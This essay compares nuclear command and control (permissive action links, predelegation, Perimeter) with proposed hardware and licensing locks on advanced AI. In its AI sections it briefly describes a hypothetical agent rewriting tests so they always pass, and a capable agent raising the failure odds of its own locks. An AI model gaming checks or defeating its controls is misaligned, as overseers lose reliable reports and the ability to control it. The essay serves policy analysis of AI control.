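# The nuclear always/never dilemma as a model for controlling advanced AI

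## What the nuclear always/never dilemma is

The always/never dilemma is the conflict between a state's demand that its nuclear weapons always work when a legitimate authority orders their use and its demand that they never go off otherwise. Most measures that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet, so every nuclear-armed state has to balance the two in its command and control, which is the people, procedures and equipment through which its leaders direct the weapons.

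Officials and analysts, many of them American, now look to this history for help with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They borrow everything from loose talk of an arms race to specific proposals such as a "Permissive Action Link for AI", named after the lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear warhead without the right code.

Discussions of the nuclear dilemma usually start with *Guarding the Guardians*, political scientist Peter Feaver's (1992) study of civilian control over the US arsenal. *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) describes Feaver's two demands in some detail. "Always" requires that the weapons, and their communication links to the people who decide, survive a first attack long enough for the state to strike back. Otherwise, the state is open to preemption, in which the enemy destroys its weapons, and decapitation, in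 which the enemy destroys its command centres. "Never" rules out accidental launches and launches by soldiers without a proper order.

In an always failure, the weapon does not act when a legitimate authority orders its use. In a never failure, it acts by accident, by mistake or without legitimate authority.

Feaver and Geers later described a trilemma in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, adding a demand for much stricter civilian control than conventional weapons require. This third demand matters because "legitimate authority" can include authority delegated in advance. A general who launches in a real war under a standing instruction from the president arguably satisfies both "always" and "never", even though no elected leader made the decision that day.

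### Who holds the means of use

Feaver's main distinction is between assertive control, in which political leaders keep the ability to fire nuclear weapons to themselves, and delegative control, in which military commanders have it. To judge where a country falls between these two extremes, Arceneaux looks at whether it keeps warheads apart from missiles, whether its weapons carry coded locks, and whether officers in a crisis must follow detailed procedures or can improvise.

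Arceneaux places India near the assertive end and Pakistan near the other. In India, civilian agencies hold the nuclear components, the military has the delivery vehicles, and arming a warhead requires two codes entered simultaneously. In Pakistan, officers can assemble weapons quickly and face fewer technical barriers. Feaver's theory predicted the reverse, that states with a politically obedient military would delegate more because their leaders have less to fear from it. Arceneaux found that Pakistan's army, which had repeatedly intervened in politics, got the weapons on the terms it wanted.

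The two types also fail differently when orders stop coming. Vipin Narang's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (2019) describes assertive systems as failing safe, because nothing launches without input from the centre. Delegative systems fail deadly, because whoever has the weapons can still use them. British missile submarines are an example of a delegative system, since the crew has on board all the information it needs to launch.

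Narang used the assertive/delegative distinction in his earlier work but came to think it had hampered the field. He argues that all states delegate at some point, and that the useful question is when. China appears to wait until very late in a war, perhaps until after it has absorbed a nuclear strike. Arceneaux classifies Pakistan as delegative, but Narang sees it as highly assertive in peacetime and liable to turn "dangerously delegative" early in a crisis. During the Cold War, the United States delegated control over much of its force in peacetime because it trusted its procedures and people. Narang also distinguishes the ability to use a weapon from the authority to use it, since an officer may have either one without the other.

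### Why the two demands conflict

A surprise attack is the hardest case for "always". If the first missiles kill the president or cut communications with the forces, a weapon that needs a code from Washington is useless. One remedy is predelegation, in which leaders authorise subordinates in advance to act when the leaders can't be reached. In 1957 President Eisenhower approved instructions that allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances when time "clearly does not permit" a decision by the president. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders had predelegated authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

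Predelegation costs almost nothing compared with a communications network that could survive every imaginable attack, and it keeps legal authority with the president, who can take command again if communications are restored. But a commander who may have to act without Washington must already have everything that a valid launch order requires. Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander must be able to make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain of command. The safeguard at that point is the commander's integrity. General Curtis LeMay, who led the US bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack he would destroy them before they left the ground, although it was not clear that this decision was his to make.

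Accidents, mutinies and false alarms are all reasons to keep tight control of nuclear weapons. In April 1961, French generals in Algeria rebelled while a nuclear device was awaiting a test in the Algerian desert. One of the coup's leaders sent word not to explode the "little bomb" but to keep it, because it would be useful. President de Gaulle's government went ahead with the test within days. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects this episode and three others from countries in political turmoil. In the same volume, Bruno Tertrais writes that weapons should be dispersed and mobile, with authority to use them delegated in advance, if they are to survive an attack, but should be kept under guard in a few places, with the codes stored elsewhere, if they are to stay secure.

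### A series of locks

A small calculation makes the trade-off visible. Suppose that a weapon has *n* locks and that all of them must open before it can fire. Each lock has a probability of 0.01 of staying shut on a valid order and a probability of 0.01 of letting an invalid order through. If the locks fail independently of one another, then

- the probability that the weapon works on a valid order is 0.99ⁿ;
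- the probability that an invalid order gets through is 0.01ⁿ.

With one lock, the weapon works 99% of the time, and 1 invalid order in 100 succeeds. With three locks, it works about 97% of the time, and 1 invalid order in a million succeeds. Each extra lock makes wrongful use a hundred times rarer and reduces readiness by about one percentage point. A war planner who expects to need hundreds of weapons at short notice may object to this tradeoff, even though it looks favorable.

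Other arrangements of the same three locks give very different results.

| Arrangement | Works on a valid order | Lets an invalid order through |
|---|---|---|
| One lock | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| Three locks, all must open | 97.03% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three locks, any one is enough | 99.9999% | about 3 in 100 |
| Three locks, any two are enough | 99.97% | about 3 in 10,000 |

The "any one" arrangement resembles predelegation to three commanders, each of whom can act alone. The weapon almost certainly fires when it should, but there are now three ways for it to fire when it should not. Requiring two locks out of three, as in the last row, makes both kinds of failure less likely than with a single lock. With enough independent parts, an engineer can reduce both together, so the dilemma is not mathematically inevitable.

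This reasoning assumes that the locks are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the odds that the next will fail. A thief who has beaten the first lock still has only a 1 in 100 chance against the second, and an attack that jams one lock does nothing to the others. But real safeguards often share a weakness. The same officer may know all three codes, or all three locks may contain the same flawed component. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards that people thought were independent.

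Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that opens every lock at once. The three-lock weapon would then accept about 1 in 1,000 invalid orders, a thousand times the rate in the table. Adding a fourth or a tenth lock would barely reduce that rate, so anyone who wants to lower it has to find the shared fault.

Safeguards can also create hazards, and an intruder alarm once pushed U.S. nuclear forces toward war. Tertrais recounts that one night in October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear for an intruder and raised the alarm, which set off klaxons at other bases in the region. At Volk Field, a faulty system sounded the signal for a nuclear attack instead, and fighters armed with nuclear weapons scrambled for takeoff.

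These figures are probabilities per attempt, and they assume that an attempt ends. Narang notes that coded locks have only ever been meant to delay unauthorised use. Someone who has a weapon for a month has a better chance of using it than someone who has it for an hour.

### Three kinds of wrongful use

The invalid orders in the calculation cover only part of what can go wrong. Wrongful use comes in at least three forms.

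An accident is an explosion or launch that nobody intended, caused by a crash, a fire, a design fault or careless handling. In unauthorised use, someone deliberately fires the weapon without proper authority. Arceneaux distinguishes the officer who subverts the chain of command for private ends from the field commander who, facing defeat, decides that the weapons must be used. Feaver's book treats use by a third party separately, but a lock has to stop outsiders and disloyal insiders in much the same way. The remaining form is authorised use based on false information, in which the right person gives a valid order for a bad reason, such as a false warning of an attack.

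A Department of Defense directive (2013) treats accidents and unauthorised use separately. One standard requires measures to prevent a nuclear yield from weapons in accidents. A second requires measures to prevent deliberate arming or launch except on the order of a competent authority. Another covers inadvertent arming and launch. Coded locks help meet the standard on deliberate acts. The department's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines use control as the measures that allow authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use.

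A lock does little to prevent accidents, because an accident can happen without anyone giving an order or entering a code. If the heat of a burning aircraft can set off a warhead's explosives, it can do so even when the weapon is locked, so engineers have to prevent such accidents through the weapon's design.

A lock does not stop an order based on false information. By Tertrais's account, two days after the Duluth alarm, US air defence radar picked up an unidentified object in space while operators were running a test tape, and the command post concluded that Cuba had launched a missile at Florida. If a president had ordered retaliation because of that report, the codes would have been genuine and the three locks would have opened with the full 97% reliability. Work on the "always" side makes a mistaken order more likely to be carried out. *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control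 System?* (2019), by the former Pentagon official Paul Davis, lists "ill-informed or unwise employment" of nuclear weapons, alongside accidents and loss of control, among the things a modernised US system should do more to avoid.

Even unauthorised use can be only partly prevented by locks, because a lock can't check whether the person with the code has any right to it. That is a political question, and in a coup people may disagree about the answer. Feaver writes in Sokolski and Tertrais's volume that during the August 1991 coup in Moscow, the plotters for a time had what they needed to issue apparently authoritative orders to the strategic forces, perhaps including an order to launch.

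### AI models, agents and AGI

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training. In older systems, programmers wrote the rules by hand. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that militaries have used such rule-based automation in nuclear operations for decades, and that it works well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones. A modern model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the model performs well on examples and practice tasks. For most purposes, the weights are the model, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Engineers cannot tell from the weights what the model will do in every situation.

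Some AI models do one job, such as sorting satellite images. Others, including the large language models behind chatbots, are general-purpose. They write, program, answer questions and reason through problems their developers never specifically prepared them for. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a general-purpose model, that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. It may search the web, run programs, send messages or direct other agents.

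Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, so people who agree on what a system can do may still disagree on whether it counts as AGI. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses humans in every intellectual field.

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. It need not involve malice. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, which can differ from what people wanted. Horowitz and his colleagues warned in 2019 that AI tools can learn in ways at odds with their designers' intent. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make software pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests so that they always pass. The order was valid and came from the right person, and the agent acted only when told to. On a literal reading, this is neither an always failure nor a never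 failure, even though the software is still broken.

The case is trivial, but it raises the question of whether "works when ordered, never otherwise" can specify an acceptable AI system. The nuclear model depends on the answer. The phrase is a nearly complete specification for a warhead, because a warhead does one thing and an order to use it leaves no choices open. An order to an agent sets a goal but leaves most of the means open. Anyone who wants to keep the specification has to either say which means the order covers or argue that the worst dangers of AI are theft and misuse by people, which the phrase fits rather well.

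### The argument over nuclear comparisons

People were comparing AI with the bomb long before anyone asked this narrower question, and many see both merits and flaws in the comparison. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945, brought together more than 60 people from the nuclear and AI fields in Washington. Its report on the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), calls the analogy "informative and incomplete". Participants saw similarities in the potential for catastrophe, the huge investment and the danger of an arms race. The differences they listed are mostly about who is in charge. Governments built and kept the bomb, while private companies develop AI, mainly for commercial ends. Several participants objected to the Washington habit of invoking the Manhattan Project, because a government that is not the main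 builder cannot manage the problem through secrecy and direct control. They also doubted that anyone could create a full AI counterpart to the treaties and inspections that limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, explains part of that doubt in a paper for the meeting. Nuclear inspectors can count enriched uranium and plutonium, and they know from physics roughly how much makes a bomb. Computing power has no such threshold, because data and training methods also determine how dangerous a model is. Yet Panda finds other nuclear lessons useful. Crises like the one in 1962 arose more from misperception, poor communication and badly run organisations than from the weapons themselves, and he expects the same problems around AI. He also recommends that militaries vet the people who work with powerful AI systems, much as the United States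 vets those who handle nuclear weapons.

These objections are stronger against copying nuclear diplomacy than against copying nuclear command and control, because a company or army that has a powerful AI system still needs to decide who may use it and how to stop everyone else, regardless of who built it.

Iskander Rehman makes a broader objection in a November 2025 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He grants the comparison "a partial utility" and thinks strategists will find much of value in Cold War writing on deterrence. But he sees no nuclear equivalent of the alignment problem, the task of keeping a superintelligent system's values and actions compatible with its owner's objectives. He writes that even the doomsday machine feared during the Cold War was an object, whereas an advanced AI might be an actor with a will of its own. Nuclear security is essentially about controlling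 people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

Rehman's point is about superintelligence and has less force for a system that only sorts images. Where it applies, it undermines the calculation of how likely the locks are to fail. Unlike a warhead, a capable agent with unintended aims might raise the probability that its locks fail, and might do so for all of them at once.

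## How locks and codes prevent unauthorised nuclear use

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon. It is an electrical switch that holds a circuit open, and the weapon cannot arm until the correct code closes that circuit.

The United States still classifies the details of its nuclear locks and codes. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, has compiled what is publicly known from congressional testimony, declassified papers and books by former officials. He published his account on a Columbia University web page and says which parts are guesses.

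### Inside the weapon

The earliest locks were three-digit mechanical combination locks. Some blocked the space into which a crew had to insert a firing component, some broke an electrical circuit, and some only covered the arming controls. Later versions had four digits, so that two people could each know half the combination.

In 1961 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described an improved prototype lock with two parts joined by a cable. The user entered the code at a connector near the weapon's surface, and a decoder deep inside received it. Without the right signal, the decoder kept critical arming circuits open, so the capacitors that fire the detonators could not charge. Bellovin had guessed that the lock sat between the capacitors and the detonators, but he thinks Agnew's arrangement makes more sense. A lock in the position he had guessed would have needed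 92 switches on one early bomb, which had 92 detonation points, and a bomb with charged capacitors is already dangerous.

Production models came in lettered categories. The public list has no category E.

| Lock | Digits | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3, later 4 | A mechanical barrier to arming |
| Category A | 4 (some sources give 5) | An electromechanical switch for missile warheads, which crews opened with a portable device |
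| Category B | 4 | Control from an aircraft cockpit; staff could check the code, change it or relock the bomb |
| Category C | 6 | Disabling of the bomb after too many wrong codes, as on late category B models |
| Category D | 6 | Several codes for one weapon, including codes for training and for disabling it |
| Category F | 12 | A much longer code |

The early codes were short enough to guess. A thief who needs ten seconds per attempt can try every three-digit combination in under three hours and every four-digit one in 28 hours. Six digits would take 116 days, and twelve would take about 300,000 years. Limiting the number of attempts adds even more protection. If a six-digit lock disables the weapon after five wrong tries, the thief's chance of guessing the code is 1 in 200,000.

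A thief who wired around the lock was a bigger worry than one who guessed the code. Designers saw early on that a PAL simply attached to a weapon's circuitry would be fairly easy to bypass, so they buried later ones deep inside the weapon and enclosed the PAL, or the whole weapon, in a protective skin. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory began work on a weapon that would become unusable if anyone interfered with its PAL, and by 1964 they had shown that the idea worked. The finished design went into PAL categories D and F. After too many false codes or an attempted bypass, the weapon has to go back to the factory for reassembly. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in 1987 that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory was believed unable to cause a detonation without the code. Admiral Gerald Miller was more cautious in 1976, telling Congress only that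 PALs were meant to "reduce the probability" of an unauthorised detonation.

An enemy might deliberately trigger this protection, which creates a risk on the "always" side. The skin senses X-rays, for example, because a thief might use them to look inside. But nuclear explosions release much of their energy as X-rays, and military planners have considered using those X-rays against incoming warheads. The skin therefore has to respond to a thief's X-rays without giving an enemy an easy way to disable the weapon in flight.

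### What is public and what is guesswork

Many people believe that modern PALs encrypt the firing information. An implosion weapon must fire its detonators with a tolerance of about 100 nanoseconds. If the weapon stored the timings only in encrypted form, with the arming code as the key, a thief who cut out the lock would still lack the timings needed to set off the bomb.

The design is attractive, but Bellovin's Columbia University page reports no evidence that anyone has used it. The simplest version does not fit categories D and F, which accept several codes, including a training code that produces a useful response without unlocking anything. The best hint in the design's favour is Donald Cotter's 1987 statement that the switch and its controller used "cryptological techniques". Bellovin guesses that the models up to category D were electromechanical devices with rotors, and that category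 F combines control of the detonator current with the tamper-resistant skin. He thinks it plausible that category F also encrypts some of the timing signals that affect the size of the explosion.

The separation of codes from orders is better documented. Feaver distinguishes the enabling message, which carries the PAL code, from the authorisation message, which orders the weapon's use. The codes that a US president carries only prove who the president is, so losing them does not reveal the PAL codes. Jimmy Carter's codes once went to the dry cleaner's with his clothes, and the FBI took Ronald Reagan's while he was in hospital after the attempt on his life.

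The separation can also be physical. When B-1 bombers were on alert, ground staff unlocked the PALs before takeoff. A different device, the coded switch, then stopped the crew from using the bombs until they received an authorisation code.

### American bombs on allied runways

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO allies whose own pilots would deliver them, although American law required American control. Agnew accompanied members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy when they inspected the bases around that time. An aircraft loaded with fully operational nuclear weapons stood on a runway in Germany or Turkey (the accounts are hazy), with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot decided to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot,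 and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

The Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories devised a coded switch to go inside a warhead, and Sandia showed a prototype at congressional hearings in the spring of 1961. By then, President Kennedy had taken up the problem himself. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*, a catalogue of presidential national security orders, includes an April 1961 entry on securing nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use.

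Kennedy gave the main order on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), better known as National Security Action Memorandum 160. It committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would fire them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had offered him five options. The narrowest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the widest, which Wiesner expected to cost about $23.4 million and to be complete by August 1964.

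Wiesner's memo to Kennedy also set out what a lock might be for. He listed four aims, each technically harder than the one before:

- to stop a single psychotic individual;
- to meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat;
- to make a weapon useless to any group or foreign power that seized it by force.

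Wiesner thought existing measures already met the first aim, at least in part. The last could not be met until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. The equipment available in 1962 was crude. Some bombs would get a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, and crews would keep the plugs for short-range missiles and artillery shells in self-destructing safes. Wiesner proposed no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear missile that might be deployed near the front line.

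Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, traces Kennedy's order to fears about the host countries and about Warsaw Pact troops overrunning a base before anyone could fire or remove the weapons. He rejects the popular idea that the order was originally meant to restrain rogue American officers. Wiesner's third aim shows that American forces were at least part of the discussion. But the order applied only to weapons assigned to NATO, so it did not change the bombers and missiles in the United States.

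### How the "always" demand slowed adoption

Commanders objected that a lock might jam or a code might never arrive. Wiesner thought the devices were too simple to make the weapons less reliable. He treated delivering the codes as a problem of communication and management, and pointed out that any level of command could hold them. In an emergency, the government could release the codes to the American custodians in the field, and the weapons would then be as ready as they had been without locks.

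A PAL's protection therefore depends on who holds the code. If the code stays at a high headquarters, the lock stops everyone at the base. If the American custodian has it, the lock still stops thieves and allied pilots but not the custodian.

The armed forces resisted PALs for a long time because they feared malfunctions and a loss of independence. Bellovin adds that many senior generals considered Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. The armed forces eventually accepted the locks because they also helped with "always". In a tense period, commanders could keep control of locked weapons while spreading them over more sites, which made them harder to destroy or capture.

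Fitting the locks took far longer than Wiesner had estimated. Some weapons had PALs by the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, but the Jupiters in Turkey did not. Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs of Staff order the US commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made the programme a top government priority. But in 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs and that some of those countries' commanders wanted the weapons. Fitting the remaining locks took two more years, and many of the locks were of the oldest type. In 1981 mechanical locks still protected about half of the US nuclear weapons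 in Europe.

The US Navy kept PALs off its submarine missiles for decades. A submarine at sea is hard to capture and has no foreign nationals in charge of its weapons. Radio contact is also unreliable, so a code sent from Washington might not get through. The Navy instead relied on a procedure that involved the public-address system, several keys and most of the crew. It added a use-control system to the submarine fleet only in the late 1990s, apparently one similar to the coded switches on bombers.

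Eisenhower's predelegation also limited the locks' effect, because the commanders it covered needed the unlocking codes to use their authority. Kennedy wanted tighter central control, but for years some US officers could still order the locks opened without the president.

Cotter described a compromise between limiting how many people have the codes, to keep control, and storing them at enough sites that an attack is unlikely to destroy them all. The planners gave high priority to surviving an attack. According to Bellovin's Columbia University page, PAL codes are fairly widely distributed, though not to the commanders of individual weapons. A much smaller group holds the authorisation codes, and the extent of delegation remains secret.

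### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

The Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the United States' intercontinental missiles and long-range bombers. One general who had served under its commander, Thomas Power, later said he used to worry that Power was not stable, because Power could have launched the force under certain conditions. In August 1963, officials put off a decision on permissive action links (PALs) for the new Minuteman missile until they had a feasibility report (Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). SAC's underground launch centres eventually got panels with eight code switches, which crews used to "enable" a missile, or make it ready to accept a launch command.

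Bruce Blair served in one of those launch centres in the early 1970s and later became a prominent critic of US nuclear procedures. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, wrote that SAC had quietly set the locks to all zeros so that they could not delay a wartime launch. The checklist required his crew to make sure that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. Robert McNamara, who believed he had personally seen to the locks as defence secretary, said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him about this.

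The House Armed Services Committee eventually asked the Air Force about the story. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman.

Blair (2015) cited documents in response. In the Minuteman manual in force in June 1973, the code switches were to be "set at 00000000" under normal conditions. The launch checklist had no step for entering a code, only one for turning a switch to "enable". By March 1978 the checklist included a step for inserting an unlock code. SAC's official history for 1977 explains the change by describing a plan to end the launch centres' independent ability to launch by "removing the launch enable code" from them, and to install panels that would work only with a code sent in the launch order.

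These documents establish the most important part of Blair's claim, that before 1977 a crew could enable its missiles without receiving anything from outside. The SAC history is the best evidence, because SAC's own historians wrote it in 1978, long before the public dispute. It is less certain that the zeros were the code. In the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel, so the zeros may have been a neutral setting while the equipment supplied a stored code. In that case the Air Force's denial could be literally true. It could also be true in the narrower sense that nobody has ever enabled a Minuteman to fight a war. On any of these readings, the panel would not have stopped a crew from enabling its missiles on an invalid order, and it added a small chance of jamming.

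Blair's account of SAC's motive rests mostly on his own testimony, but it fits a wider pattern. In a review of Eric Schlosser's history of US nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) agreed that the need for readily usable weapons had repeatedly overridden concern for safety. Blair also accused the Air Force of violating the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive, though its terms covered only weapons assigned to NATO.

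Sources give two explanations for why real codes arrived in 1977. Bellovin credits Blair, who had spent years warning the Air Force and Congress that terrorists might seize a launch centre. The SAC history attributes the change to staffing. SAC wanted fewer Minuteman crew members (a third fewer, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting*), and the new schedule let one of the two officers on duty sleep. This weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, so SAC needed a technical substitute and chose a code from outside the launch centre.

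The older two-key safeguard was weaker than it looked. The keys were several metres apart and had to be turned within a few seconds of each other, so that one person could not launch alone. Bellovin has read that launch officers kept discovering the same way round this, by fastening a spoon to one key and pulling it with a string while turning the other. Today, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command provide the codes for enabling and launching a Minuteman III.

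### British submarines without PALs

Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and has no PALs on any of them. In 1995 Lord Kennet asked in Parliament whether the American-made Trident missiles would have coded locks and, if so, whether Britain alone would control them. This mattered because whoever controls the codes can veto the weapon's use. The minister replied that the government did not comment in detail on such arrangements, but that the deterrent was fully independent (Hansard, 1995). In *Britain has full operational control over Trident*, George Allison cites the absence of PALs as part of the evidence that the United States has no such veto.

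The Ministry of Defence said in 2007 that launching a missile takes a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150, which makes PAL-type safeguards "not relevant" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2007). In *United Kingdom* (2019), Rear Admiral John Gower, who was responsible for nuclear policy at the ministry, instead attributes the absence of PALs to the policy of "last resort". A new prime minister writes a letter to the commanding officer of each missile submarine with instructions to follow if an attack destroys the government and its communications. If the submarine needed a code from London to launch, the government could not send it after such an attack.

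The British system still has strict checks. Two officers, neither of them the captain, must authenticate a launch order and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material. The captain may open the prime minister's letter only after a long and complicated process to establish that the country has been devastated. These steps protect against a forged order or a single disloyal officer. They would be much less effective if key members of the crew agreed to launch without authority, whereas an external code would still be an obstacle. Such an agreement is unlikely, given the ministry's point about numbers, but Gower's point explains why Britain accepts the remaining risk.

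### Perimeter and the guarantee of retaliation

Soviet leaders also feared losing the ability to give orders, especially once American submarines carried missiles accurate enough to destroy command centres with only a few minutes' warning. They built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if the leadership was dead. It entered service in January 1985.

Valery Yarynich, one of the developers of the Soviet Perimeter system, described how it works. Perimeter stays dormant until a senior official switches it on in a crisis. Its sensors then monitor for the seismic shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If they indicate a strike on Soviet soil, the system checks whether the communication links to the General Staff still work. If the links work and some time passes without further signs of attack, it shuts down, on the assumption that someone who can order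 retaliation is still alive. If the links have failed, launch authority passes to the duty officers in a deep bunker, who can bypass the normal chain of command. They fire command rockets, which fly over the missile forces and broadcast launch orders to them.

Former Soviet officials have contradicted one another about those officers' role. One general said in 1992 that the system would launch all missiles automatically, while another said that the leadership had considered automatic launch and rejected it as too dangerous. In more recent accounts, a human generally makes the final decision to launch.

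A PAL keeps an American weapon locked if no code arrives, whereas under Perimeter the loss of contact with the leadership is one of the conditions for launch. Yarynich nevertheless thought that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader with an unconfirmed warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This is a serious argument, but avoiding a mistake then depends on the sensors and a few officers in a bunker.

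The Soviet Union seems to have relied mainly on personnel to prevent unauthorised use. The former US Air Force secretary Thomas Reed described "people watching people who watched still other people", although one Soviet general implied that the country also used technical controls.

### What a PAL does not check

Since a PAL responds only to a code, it cannot stop an order that is unlawful, unwise or based on a false warning, or correct a malfunction in the launch equipment. Blair quotes a warning in a 1962 Minuteman manual that, after a particular alarm, one more error or fault could start a countdown. The crew could prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes by recalibrating the missile. After that, he writes, SAC's only remedy was to park a truck on the silo lid with the gearbox in neutral and hope it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened.

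PALs are also most useful before the first authorised nuclear strike. A War on the Rocks article notes that they are meant to keep warheads safe in transit and storage. It argues that the danger of unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, when forces need flexibility but leaders still want tight control.

In *The Author Responds*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) complained that a critic had answered his warning about mistaken launches by describing protections against unauthorised ones. Von Hippel was worried about a president who has less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles on warning of an attack, while Strategic Command believes the warning and presses for a launch. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, called for major changes to US launch procedures to reduce this danger and to restrain a president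 who wanted to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause.

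## Proposed locks for AI and the case for sharing them with rivals

In 2020 Jason Matheny called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI", a safety device that the United States would want its rivals to have too. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so a good lock on Soviet weapons was in America's interest. Matheny was then a member of the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise it, and the founding director of a Georgetown University research centre, according to CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*.

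The commission published its final report in 2021. Its chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, recommends research on standard ways to stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming an advanced autonomous weapon. The commissioners thought the United States might share these methods with Russia and China. An endnote cites the sharing of PAL technology with the Soviet Union as a precedent but adds that AI may have no equivalent. An equivalent would have to reduce the risk of "unauthorized or accidental escalation by an AI system" without making that system much better at fighting. NSCAI's online summary of the chapter keeps the recommendation but omits the sentence about sharing and the endnote.

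A permissive action link (PAL) would not meet every requirement in the endnote. It locks out unauthorised people, but "escalation by an AI system" is a fault in the weapon's own behaviour, which such a lock would not correct. The locks that engineers have worked out in most detail all guard against people, and whether a capable agent could open its own lock is a separate problem.

### Where an AI lock could go

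A PAL sits inside the warhead, so anyone who steals the weapon takes the lock with it. A thief who copies a model's weights has only a file, and the owner may not notice, because the original is still there. The lock therefore has to go on something needed to use the file, such as the chips that run the model or the key that decrypts the weights.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* for applying controls to chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send, but chips are physical objects, and a handful of companies design and make the advanced ones. High-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule about them would barely affect other electronics.

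| Proposed lock | What it blocks | Who holds the code | If someone tampers | Cost to "always" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable chip licence | Use of a chip beyond a set amount of work | A licence provider, such as the chip maker or a government | Unsettled: the chip could stop, slow down or only report it | Chips halt if no new licence arrives |
| Location verification | Nothing by itself; it reveals a chip in the wrong place | Each chip holds its own secret key, and a regulator's servers check the replies | A missing or odd reply counts against the owner | False alarms, and conflict with isolated data centres |
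| Encrypted weights | Use of a copied model on unapproved chips | The developer, or a service that manages its keys | The device storing the keys can erase them | Losing the key means losing the model |
| Multi-party approval | Copying of the weights by one insider | Several people or organisations, each with a share | One stolen share is useless by itself | Work waits for absent approvers |

### Licences that expire

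A renewable licence is a temporary password that lets a chip do a fixed amount of computing. The chip needs a meter to count the work and a throttle to slow or stop it when the allowance runs out. O'Gara and colleagues draw on a design by James Petrie, who favours counting clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations. These cycles are easy to track, fairly hard to falsify and a reasonable proxy for the work done in training a model.

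Petrie's design has three defences against forged or recycled licences. The provider signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can alter. Licences also carry rising serial numbers, so the chip can reject licences it has already used. Each licence works only on the chip it names. Much of this technology is familiar, and Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips.

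A PAL stays unlocked after someone enters the code, until someone locks it again. A chip licence expires on its own, so it fails safe in Narang's sense, but it also locks the owner out whenever the connection breaks.

Suppose a licence covers 24 hours of full use and the data centre fetches a new one each day. Thieves who take the chips can use them for at most 24 hours, and for about 12 on average if they steal them at a random time. If a cyberattack or a damaged cable then cuts the legitimate owner's link to the licence provider for three days, the owner's chips run until the current licence expires and sit idle for the remaining 48 to 72 hours.

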